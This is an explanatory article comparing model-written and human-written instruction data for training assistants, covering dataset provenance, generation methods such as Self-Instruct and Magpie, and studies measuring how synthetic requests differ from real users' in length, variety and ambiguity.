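# Model-Generated and Human-Written Instruction Data for Alignment, and the Case for Mixing Them

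## What is instruction data, and who writes it?

Instruction data is a set of examples that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. Each example pairs an instruction (also called a prompt or a query), which is a request a user might make, with a response, which is the answer developers want the model to learn to give. Developers of early assistants relied heavily on people to write both. That work is slow and expensive, and since late 2022 researchers have given more and more of it to language models. For example, *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used a model to generate about 52,000 instructions for roughly $600.

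The worry about this shift is that models write tidier and more ordinary requests than people do, and that an assistant trained on them will cope badly with real users. One proposed remedy is to combine human-written data with model-written data, also called synthetic data. The instruction and the response in a pair can have different authors, and a person might write one better while a model writes the other better. The phrase "human data" tends to hide this distinction, which matters for both the worry and the remedy.

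### What the training does

A pretrained model has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, which is different from learning to answer requests. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, usually responded to a task description with irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should have. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, scored by word overlap with a reference answer, GPT-3 got 6.8 out of 100. After training on pairs of instructions and responses, it got 39.9. GPT-3 had generated those pairs from a small human-written starter set, so little of the improvement can have come from new knowledge, and the training mostly changed how the model responds to requests.

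This training is instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers take the pretrained model, here the student model, and a list $D$ of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an instruction and $y$ its response. They then adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as they can:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_{(x,y)\in D}|y|}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

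The form comes from *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, a survey of the field by Han, Yang and colleagues (2025). $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the response's length. If a response has two tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is the average of 0.69 and 1.39, or about 1.04. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. Dividing by the total number of tokens gives every token equal weight, so a long response influences the student more than a short one.

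The instruction enters the loss only as a condition. Wang and colleagues gave instruction tokens zero weight because they found that this worked better, so their student was not trained to write requests. The instructions determine which situations the student learns to handle. If every instruction in $D$ includes the details it needs, the loss does not directly reward a sensible response to one that lacks them, and the student's behaviour there depends on how it generalises from the clear cases. This is how whoever writes the instructions could affect the finished assistant.

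Instruction tuning is one stage of several. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, describe the usual order as pretraining, then instruction tuning, then an optional round of reinforcement learning from human feedback. That last stage uses preference data, which are judgements of which of two responses to the same instruction is better. In the classic version, developers train a reward model on the judgements, the student writes its own responses, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A shortcut, direct preference optimisation, does without the reward model and minimises

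$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the student, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a reference model for comparison (normally a frozen copy of the student from before this stage), $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a scaling constant. The loss falls when the student, relative to the reference, shifts probability from $y_l$ towards $y_w$. So instruction tuning gives the student one answer to imitate, while preference training gives it a direction between two. Both need a stock of instructions $x$, and somebody or something has to write them.

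### Who wrote which half

*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) sorts public datasets by who wrote the instruction and who wrote the response, and the same method works for nearly every dataset in this field.

| Instruction | Response | Examples | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | Dolly, OpenAssistant | Staff of one company; a crowd of 13,500 |
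| People | Models | LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat | Visitors to free chatbots; the chatbots |
| Models | Models | Alpaca, Magpie | GPT-3.5; Llama-3-Instruct |
| Models | People | Instruction backtranslation | A Llama model; authors of web pages |

The bottom row is unusual because the people who wrote the responses were not answering anyone. Yan describes in *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* how researchers at Meta took 502,000 self-contained passages from web pages, treated each as a response, and had a model write an instruction that the passage might answer. They trained the model to do this on 3,200 human-written pairs from OpenAssistant. A model then scored the resulting pairs out of five, and the researchers kept those with high scores.

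Labels in the literature often don't distinguish who wrote the instructions from who wrote the responses. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) counts WildChat among "human-written datasets", although GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote every response in it. A claim that human data is better or worse than model-written data should therefore specify whether the instructions or the responses differed. Instructions can also be reused without their original responses. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the users' prompts were valuable on their own and that other models could regenerate the answers. Ma and colleagues later kept about 454,000 of the human instructions and regenerated the responses with other models.

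### Inventing a request and wanting something

Two quite different kinds of people write instruction data. Some invent requests because they were asked to, and Dolly is the clearest case. Databricks, a data and AI company, wanted a training set free of OpenAI's output. Willison reported in *Free Dolly* that it recruited 5,000 of its employees to help put together 15,000 pairs. They wrote within set categories, such as brainstorming, classification and summarisation, which Databricks took from OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, described the work as "kind of doing a reverse Jeopardy" in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). An employee who writes a summarisation request for this purpose doesn't need the summary, so nothing goes wrong for that employee if the request is unlike anything a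 customer would type.

Chat logs record real conversations between assistants and people who want an answer, or at least want to see what the model will do. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, which Zheng and colleagues collected from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August 2023. Their website was free, required no registration and did not pay users. Visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side, and regular leaderboards kept them coming back. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to users who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. They collected a little over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. They found 68 languages in the data. English made up 53% of turns, Chinese 13% and Russian 12%. About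 41% of the conversations had more than one exchange.

These are real requests, but neither collection is a fair sample of what people in general ask. In a sample of English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, most questions were about coding and software. In a similar sample from WildChat, 6.7% were about coding and 62% were requests for help with writing. The settings explain some of this difference. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS chats as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models. Zheng and colleagues also found clusters of near-identical prompts among these chats, which may have come from scripts.

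WildChat has a similar problem. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later release of WildChat, drawn from 4.8 million conversations, with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream consumer product, and concluded that WildChat over-represents "power" users. By the end of the period they studied, 55% of WildChat conversations asked for generated text, against 12% on Copilot, while simple factual lookups made up 17% on WildChat and 49% on Copilot. They also traced huge spikes in WildChat's later traffic to templated prompts for jobs such as translation, which look more like software calling a service than a person chatting. The logs are good evidence of how some real people phrase things, but weak evidence of how often ordinary users ask for any particular thing.

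### How a model writes an instruction

The model that writes training data is the generator model. The simplest way to get instructions from one is to show it some and ask for more, and this is what Self-Instruct does. Wang and colleagues and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each with an instruction and a worked answer. One seed asks for a breakfast without eggs that still has protein and between 700 and 1,000 calories. The procedure then repeats a loop:

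1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two from earlier rounds of generation.
2. Put them in a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks", and let GPT-3 continue from "Task 9".
3. Have the model decide whether each new task is a classification task, since those need separate handling.
4. Have the model write any input the task needs, and then the response.
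5. Filter, and add the survivors to the pool.

Step 3 is there because GPT-3 tended to favor one label when it wrote the input first. For a task about detecting grammar errors, for example, it wrote mostly grammatical sentences. For classification tasks, the researchers therefore had it choose the label first and then write an input to match.

The main filter compares each new instruction with every instruction already in the pool using ROUGE-L, a score between 0 and 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. It keeps a new instruction only if it scores below 0.7 against every existing one. This removes near-copies but misses old ideas in new wording. Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, and those that are too long or too short.

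The loop produced the instruction "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels," with the input "hello" and a correct response of five letters and two vowels. In a check of 200 samples, 92% of GPT-3's instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of its responses were acceptable, and the whole example was sound in 54% of cases. Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in 2023, used the same 175 seed tasks with a stronger generator from the GPT-3.5 family.

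Evol-Instruct makes existing instructions harder. In *WizardLM*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) argued that people write too few difficult instructions, partly because annotators tire. They had ChatGPT rewrite the instructions in Alpaca's 52,000 examples over four rounds. In each round, the procedure picks one of six prompts at random. Five of them deepen the instruction by adding a constraint, asking a deeper question, making the wording more concrete, requiring more steps of reasoning, or attaching complicated input such as a table or code. These prompts ask for something only "a bit harder" and cap the addition at 10 to 20 words. The sixth prompt asks for a new instruction in the same domain.

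The paper's running example begins with "1+1=?". One rewrite turns it into "In what situation does 1+1 not equal to 2?", while the prompt for new instructions produces a question about the speed of light in a vacuum. ChatGPT also writes the responses. A clean-up step then rejects a rewrite if ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the original, if it copies phrases from the rewriting prompt, or if the response has no content. It also rejects any rewrite whose response is under 80 words and contains "sorry", on the assumption that the model could not handle the request. Four rounds produced 250,000 instructions, from which the researchers drew 70,000 for training.

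Magpie uses no examples. Chat software normally inserts a fixed marker before a user's message to open the user's turn, then adds markers after the message to close that turn and open the assistant's. Xu, Jiang and colleagues gave only the first marker to Llama-3-Instruct, Meta's openly released chat model. A language model continues whatever text it receives, and the likely continuation of that marker is a user's request. When the model produces its end-of-turn token, the software stops and saves the request, then feeds it back in the normal way to get a response. The generated requests include "How do you handle stress and overwhelm?" and a rambling anecdote about noticing that a cup of restaurant coffee was two different colours.

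They collected four million pairs with two sizes of Llama-3, and student models trained on a selection of these pairs did well on chat benchmarks. They also extended the method to preference data by having the model answer each instruction five times and using a reward model to pick the best and worst responses.

The reason this works is not obvious. If developers mask the instruction in the loss, as in the instruction-tuning equation, which sums only over response tokens, the model is never trained to produce a user's message. Yet Xu, Jiang and colleagues report that Magpie yields good instructions even then. They guess that models retain an implicit memory of the instructions they saw as context, but leave the question to future research.

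### The human trace, and what may be missing

All three methods need almost no human labour per example, but they all build on existing data. In Self-Instruct, people wrote six of the eight instructions in every generation prompt. Xu, Jiang and colleagues reran the method with a Llama-3 generator and found that the results mostly followed the patterns of the seeds. Evol-Instruct inherits the same 175 seed tasks through Alpaca. *REFINE-AF* (2025), a later method that adds reinforcement learning from automated feedback, also inherits them, so a few afternoons' work in one university lab has influenced several methods. Magpie has no seeds, but its generator was trained on more than ten million examples that Meta has not released. Any human writing in that collection, or in the web text used for earlier training, presumably shapes the instructions the model generates.

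A thin human trace may not carry everything that live requests contain, and critics of model-written instructions point to three things in particular.

Critics most often say that model-generated instructions lack ambiguity. An underspecified request omits information needed to fulfil it as the user intends, such as "Make this shorter" from a user who has a word limit in mind but doesn't mention it. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) lists ambiguous requests among the patterns that WildChat reveals. Critics argue that a generator spells everything out because it has no purpose beyond the text it produces, and they say the same of user simulators, models that play the user through a whole conversation. Quality ratings could also favour explicit requests. The rubric that Xu, Jiang and colleagues used to rate Magpie's instructions gives its lowest grade to queries that are "unclear,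 vague, or incoherent".

Requests from a particular place also carry cultural detail, such as local schools, laws, foods and turns of phrase. The Self-Instruct seeds came from colleagues at the University of Washington, and Alpaca is entirely in English. Critics expect instructions derived from such a source to have no particular setting, or a vaguely American one.

The remaining complaint is about unusual cases, such as rare needs, dangerous requests and questions with no good answer. A generator tends to produce probable text, so improbable requests should appear less often in its output than among requests from millions of users. Evol-Instruct's designers tried to counter this by prompting for new instructions that are "even more rare", but their clean-up step then removes instructions that ChatGPT answers with an apology.

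## How do model-written requests differ from what people type?

All three complaints are based on the assumption that model-written requests differ measurably from real ones. Differences in length and form are the simplest to count. Some of the clearest comparisons come from people who build search tools, since they have logs of what customers typed.

### Length and form

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared 1,000 real queries with three synthetic sets of 1,000 each. The real queries came from the logs of a system run by the Danish national encyclopedia, which searches about 240,000 articles and writes an answer from what it finds. For the synthetic queries, GPT-5.2 read an article and wrote questions about it, with some real queries in its prompt as a guide to style. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, then rewrote every query twice, once as keywords and once as a natural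 question.

One real query is just "Menneskets anatomi" ("human anatomy"). GPT-5.2 wrote a query requesting a yes or no, with a short justification, on whether impressionism broke fundamentally with earlier European painting. The keyword version translates as "impressionism French painting 19th-century style", and the natural version as "What distinguishes impressionism from earlier European painting traditions?"

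| | Real queries | GPT-5.2 output | Rewritten as keywords | Rewritten as questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 5.5 | 19 | 6 | 14 |
| Single words | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Three words or fewer | 27.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.6% |
| Sixteen words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Well-formed sentences | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |

GPT-5.2 was given real queries in its prompt, but the queries it wrote did not resemble them. This is partly because the prompt also required each query to be self-contained and to follow a list of question types, such as comparisons, which pushes a model towards long, complete questions.

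The rewritten keyword queries are almost the same typical length as real queries, but they cluster around medium lengths instead of ranging from single words to long sentences. The rewriting prompt asked for 5 to 10 words, so a developer whose synthetic queries are too long can correct the average by asking for shorter ones and still lack very short and very long queries. The count of well-formed sentences is a cruder measure, since the categories overlap and more than a third of the keyword strings count as well-formed sentences.

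The mismatch can mislead engineers about whether a search system needs a language model to elaborate each query before searching, a step that is slow and costs money. On the real queries, ordinary search found at least one source for 72.2%. The most elaborate method, in which a model writes an imaginary answer and the system searches for similar text, raised that to 86.4%, a gain of 14.2 points. On the keyword set, the same method gained 32.9 points. The keyword queries were about as long as the real ones, so length can't explain the difference. Hussain and Nielbo attribute it to a richer vocabulary that overlaps less with the wording of the articles. They also say synthetic queries make the extra step look necessary for over 90% of queries, compared with 27.8% of real ones. That contrast looks overstated, because in their own results ordinary search found sources for at least 62% of the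 queries in every set.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that real queries were shorter, in a much smaller collection of 51 real and 31 synthetic queries. But neither comparison shows whether the synthetic queries are longer because a model wrote them or because nobody wanted the answers.

*Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) helps separate the effect of using a model from the effect of writing on request, because it includes people who were asked to write queries. The researchers generated 118,098 queries for a car-search site with a model, collected 1,214 from invited writers, most of whom worked from a card describing a persona, and took 15,304 from a month of live traffic. The model's queries averaged 17.6 words, the invited writers' 14.3 and the customers' 4.8. Of the customers' queries, 47.3% had one or two words, compared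 with 0.9% of the model's and 0.4% of the invited writers'.

Requests that people invented were much closer in length to the model's than to real customers'. Dolly's 5,000 Databricks employees raised the same problem, but here it has been measured. Paying people to write instructions may therefore not produce ones as short as real requests. The invited writers did ask for less at once than the model. Their queries filled an average of 3.17 search fields, such as a car's make or model, compared with 5.96 for the model-written queries.

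### From search boxes to chatbots

People tend to type short input into a search box, so these lengths do not carry over directly to assistants. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected conversations with models that can search the web, reports an average prompt length of 57.1 for its own users and 594.9 for a sample of WildChat. It attributes the difference to people using the two for different purposes. Hussain and Nielbo also warn that conversational settings may differ from theirs.

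Still, plenty of chatbot traffic resembles search, such as the simple factual lookups common on Bing Copilot. For that traffic, the encyclopedia is probably a fair guide. For other requests, the finding that real requests vary more in length and are less often complete sentences than model-written ones transfers better than the finding that they are short.

A direct test on chat logs also found that model-written messages resemble a user's style less than real ones do. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) hid the last user message in each of 998 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5 reconstruct it from what came before. A judge model then scored how closely each version's style resembled a user's, from 1 to 5. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The real message won 63.2% of the pairs, tied 24.9% and lost 11.8%.

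The purpose of this exercise was to validate the judge, so it took for granted that real messages ought to score higher. But the judge could hardly have separated the two so often if GPT-5 wrote the way users do, even with the earlier conversation to imitate. (How a simulated user behaves over a whole conversation is a different matter.)

### Can readers tell the difference?

With enough guidance, a model can write single requests that people find convincing. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) assembled 120 sets of three political prompts on subjects such as immigration, climate change and the war in Ukraine. Each set had one real prompt from chat logs, one made by inserting a topic phrase into a fixed template, and one written by Claude Opus 4.8. The three matched in topic, purpose and political slant. Three people and three models ranked the prompts in each set by how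 likely it was that a real person had typed them, with ties allowed.

| | Real | Template | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank from people (lower is more realistic) | 1.25 | 1.53 | 1.26 |
| Mean rank from models | 1.71 | 2.26 | 1.56 |

People rated Claude's prompts as realistic as the real ones, and the models rated them more realistic. The templated prompts, whose topic phrases Chalkidis had written by hand, were the least convincing, so how natural a request looks does not depend only on whether a person or a model wrote it.

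There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Claude had a long description of the task and 20 real prompts on the same topic to work from, which is far more help than most generators get. The people also agreed only weakly with one another. Their Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.21, against 0.65 for the models. And the test measured only whether individual prompts were plausible. A thousand plausible requests can together look nothing like a day's traffic, which may be why Claude passed this test while GPT-5.2, which also had real examples, produced a set so unlike the encyclopedia's logs.

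In a second task, annotators judged whether each prompt was asking for help with writing, information or an opinion. Their agreement with the intended labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.49 on real prompts and 0.82 on Claude's. Some of that gap exists because Claude wrote each prompt to fit a label, while the real prompts were labelled afterwards. But real users also mix purposes, and ask for information in a way that invites an opinion too. Claude's prompts had a different problem, sometimes referring to "the war" without saying which one, even though Claude's instructions said that the topic must be identifiable.

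Chalkidis then tested whether the wording of prompts changes what researchers conclude about a model. He gave GPT-5.4 mini the templated and Claude-written prompts, and three judge models scored each response from −2 to +2 according to which side it favoured. For neutral requests for information about climate change, where negative scores mean more urgency, the average score was −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with Claude's prompts. Across all 18 neutral combinations of topic and purpose, responses to templates were on average 0.48 points from neutral, compared with 0.07 for responses to Claude's prompts.

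The phrases that fill the templates were the main cause. "The Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" has to fit grammatically into dozens of sentences, and the model seems to have responded to it as a leading question. Grok 4.3 showed a similar pattern. Chalkidis left real prompts out of this stage because the logs had too few for most combinations. The way researchers construct requests can therefore change a measured political lean by more than a point on a four-point range, but the experiment doesn't show which version comes closer to what real users get.

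### How researchers measure variety

Whether a whole collection is varied needs a different measure. The usual one relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, such that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts have nothing to do with each other. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, define the diversity of $N$ instructions as one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

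$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th instruction and $\binom{N}{2}$ is the number of pairs. Take three requests: how to boil an egg, the best way to boil eggs, and help with a Python loop. Suppose the two egg requests have a similarity of 0.9, and the Python request has similarities of 0.1 and 0.2 with them. The average is 0.4, so the diversity is 0.6. Replace one egg request with a question about French tax law, so that all three pairs have a similarity of 0.1, and diversity rises to 0.9.

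They applied this to 10,000 instructions from each of several datasets. WildChat and their own dataset, WebR-Pro, both scored 0.93. Magpie scored 0.92, Evol-Instruct scored 0.88, and WebInstruct, which extracts questions and answers from web pages, scored 0.84. On this measure, model-written instructions can be as varied as people's, depending largely on the method used to produce them.

Magpie is better evidence than WebR-Pro's score that a model can cover a wide range of subjects unaided. For two-thirds of WebR-Pro's examples, GPT-4o-mini wrote a request to rework a web page, such as by summarising it, and the researchers joined the request to the page to form the full instruction. Much of the variety in those instructions probably comes from the pages, most of which people presumably wrote. Magpie had no such material.

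The score also reflects almost nothing about how many different things people ask within each subject, or whether the collection has any rare requests. It reflects how evenly a collection spreads over broad subjects. An extreme example is a collection of 10,000 requests made by copying fifteen requests on unrelated subjects about 667 times each. Two requests drawn at random would be identical about one time in fifteen and otherwise have a similarity of 0. The average similarity would therefore be about 0.067, and the diversity would be 0.93, the same as WildChat's.

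The diversity score is also not very sensitive to phrasing. The query "human anatomy" and a polished question about the structure of the human body should have quite similar embeddings. Hussain and Nielbo encountered this problem when they trained classifiers to predict which search method would suit a query. Short runs of letters worked better as input than embeddings did, which they attribute to their embedding model suppressing surface differences in favour of meaning. A set of instructions can therefore match WildChat on diversity and still contain none of its fragments or typing errors.

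Real users' questions are repetitive, so high variety in a synthetic set isn't a sign of realism. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared synthetic questions with ones that prospective users gave in a survey. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the users' questions, but only 0.233 on the synthetic set, which covered many more pages. This comparison leaves aside the fact that many of the users' questions had no fixed answer in the documents.

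*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a similar result for the users themselves, comparing them by personal attributes extracted from their conversations. Uniformly sampled WildChat users were not necessarily more diverse than the invented users in recent synthetic datasets. To get a more diverse set than all the synthetic ones, the researchers had to filter the logs and select 5,000 users for variety. Chat logs do contain unusual people, but a developer who samples at random will mostly get common ones.

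Quality ratings have a different bias. Jiang, Wang and colleagues had a model grade instructions using Magpie's approach, and it generally rated synthetic instructions as better and harder than human-written ones. Magpie's rubric penalises vagueness, so the two-word queries that customers often type would score badly. Filtering a dataset by these grades would presumably make it less like real user requests.

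### Alike answers to open requests

A well-known argument for expecting synthetic data to be narrow comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, a study of model responses by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They took 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, each with many good answers, and collected 50 responses to each from every model they tested. The average similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of the responses described it as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver.

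Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, agree that the responses are concentrated but dispute how much the figures prove. The original paper's reference point for a similarity of 0.8 is the median similarity between responses to unrelated requests, about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be expected to exceed that, because they share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format. Jiang, Chai and colleagues themselves call the reference "not a matched baseline".

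For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different. In the original data, 61.2% of pairs passed 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. So the models' responses passed this threshold two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The effect remains after accounting for the criticism, but it is far smaller than the comparison with 0.11 suggests.

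Neither paper shows whether people would do better. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and a crowd of volunteers might well favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but dropped it because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. Anyone who now pays a crowd for human-written data faces the same risk.

They also tested whether rewording the prompt helps, trying five versions on twelve topics and fifteen models. The most effective was an instruction to be a poet known for "startling, unexpected imagery". With it, the effective number of dimensions across which the embeddings spread rose from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change well within chance. The most common idea fell from 48% of the responses that could be classified to about 35%, but the share that could not be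 classified roughly doubled. Prompting clearly makes the embeddings less alike, but it is much less clear that it produces new ideas, which is another reason to be careful with a diversity score of 0.93.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models write more narrowly than people, because it includes human text for comparison. Models received the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and wrote the opening paragraph. The journalists used a wider range of grammatical constructions than any model. Instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 used a narrower range than the untuned models of 2023, apparently because they avoided specifics such as names, dates and measurements. However, the 2023 models used a wider range of grammatical word types than the journalists. The newer models also received a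 different kind of prompt, so instruction tuning may not explain the whole decline. The study also covers only news paragraphs, which are very different from requests.

For training data, this mostly concerns the responses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues used requests that real people had typed, and the models still gave similar answers. A developer who takes the instructions from WildChat and regenerates the responses with a model therefore keeps the variety in what people asked, but may teach the student model a narrow set of answers. Using several generators would help less if they all tend to give the same answers.

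Model-written instructions are not necessarily as uniform. Similarity is high when models receive the same input repeatedly, but most methods for generating instructions change the input each time. Self-Instruct draws new examples for every prompt, and WebR-Pro starts from a new web page. Responses to unrelated requests had a median similarity of 0.11, which shows that a model's outputs can differ widely when its inputs do. Magpie is the exception because its generator always starts from the same marker, yet its score was within 0.01 of WildChat's. Repetition in model-written instructions is more likely to be in their phrasing and completeness, which the embedding score would barely register.

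## Do model-written requests leave out ambiguity?

Suppose a sales manager types "List top customers" into an assistant. "Top" could mean the customers who spent the most or the ones who order most often, and the manager hasn't given a number or a period. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes underspecified requests, which lack necessary information, from ambiguous ones, which have several valid readings that each lead to a different but complete answer. The distinction isn't always clear. The paper classifies the top-customers request as missing information, but an assistant that ranked customers by revenue and said so would have fully answered one reading of it.

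Even a short factual question can have several readings. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested models on AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset that pairs each ambiguous question with precise rewrites, one for each reading. The 575 ambiguous questions had 2,460 rewrites, or about 4.3 each.

The harm depends on which part of the request is unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026) measured this for agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. When the goal was missing or ambiguous, the task completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions, in some cases because agents stopped to ask for information. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73.0. The second failure is probably worse for users, because a finished job that broke a rule they forgot to mention is harder to notice than an unfinished one.

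### Why assistants make poor users

If model-written requests rarely have such gaps, the most likely cause is the generator's training. Developers train assistants to give complete, well-organised answers, while users leave out details to save typing and often work out what they want as they go. An assistant model prompted to act as a user (a role-played simulator) still tends to state the whole task clearly, as it was trained to do in its answers.

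In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained an alternative, UserLM, on real users' messages. They started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and removed near-duplicates, including 81,196 that used the same template. GPT-4o then summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details. For example, it summarised "List to me 5 beautiful sights in Algeria" as wanting recommendations for places to see in Algeria.

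Given the summary and the conversation so far, the model learned to predict the user's next message, or a special token meaning that the user had left. This reverses the usual instruction tuning, which uses the user's message only as context for predicting the assistant's reply. The larger version, UserLM-8b, started from a pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had no assistant training.

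| | Real users | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across first messages | 94.01% | 94.55% | 74.42% |
| Words shared with the summary of the goal | 1.68% | 2.69% | 7.68% |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote it | 90.15% | 80.21% | 3.31% |

The figures for real users come from PRISM, a separate collection of conversations. GPT-4o's prompt described users as people who make typos, avoid effort and reveal information gradually, so its poor results weren't due to a lack of instructions.

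A further test links the problem more directly to assistant training. Naous and colleagues repeated the training, which used more than a million examples, this time starting from the assistant version of the same Llama model. The detector's confidence that the author was human fell from 80.21% to 56.54%, and the overlap with the summary rose from 2.69% to 8.88%, so the new training hadn't removed the effects of assistant training.

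None of these metrics measures ambiguity, since two people can use very different words and both leave nothing out. In the closest test, simulators playing the user brought 65 tasks, each a maths problem or a short Python program, to a GPT-4o assistant. Each simulator held ten conversations about each task. The assistant's solve rate was 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

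Most of that fall came from the maths problems:

| | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: details revealed | 97.1% | 76.5% |
| Maths: assistant's success | 85% | 46% |
| Coding: details revealed | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Coding: assistant's success | 70% | 63% |

Every detail in the maths problems was necessary, and UserLM-8b left out about a quarter of these details. An assistant that isn't given one of the quantities has to ask for it or guess. In coding, the two simulators revealed similar amounts of detail, and the gap was only 7 points. UserLM-8b also added demands of its own, such as a name for the function, in 45.5% of the coding conversations, and this may account for some of the gap.

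The researchers also enforced some of the vagueness. They discarded any UserLM-8b message longer than 25 words, because longer ones tended to state the whole problem, and they prevented the model from ending the conversation. The model was trained on real users, who presumably also state everything at once sometimes. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o struggled when information was missing or came in pieces, but weaker evidence of how often people withhold it.

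### People and simulators on the same tasks

For that, researchers need people and simulators to do the same tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Each participant read a description of a customer and a goal, then chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The researchers had 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same agent, and compared behaviour on four dimensions:

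- **Communication style:** length, politeness and punctuation.
- **Information pattern:** how much detail the user gives, and how early.
- **Clarification:** expressions of doubt or certainty, and questions to the agent.
- **Error reaction:** frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code, plus an order number if possible. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote a full sentence with the same details and said it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o needed three. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15.3% of turns, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o.

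A request can express uncertainty and still include every necessary fact. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%, including in tasks with clear instructions. A developer who searches synthetic requests for phrases such as "I'm not sure" could therefore mistake complete requests for ambiguous ones.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in a higher share with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to simulators that give information early, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and never get really annoyed. Missing information can therefore explain only part of the 14-point gap. The success rates are also a rough measure, because τ-bench checks whether the final database matches an expected result. Of the conversations that failed this check, participants judged 70.6% successful.

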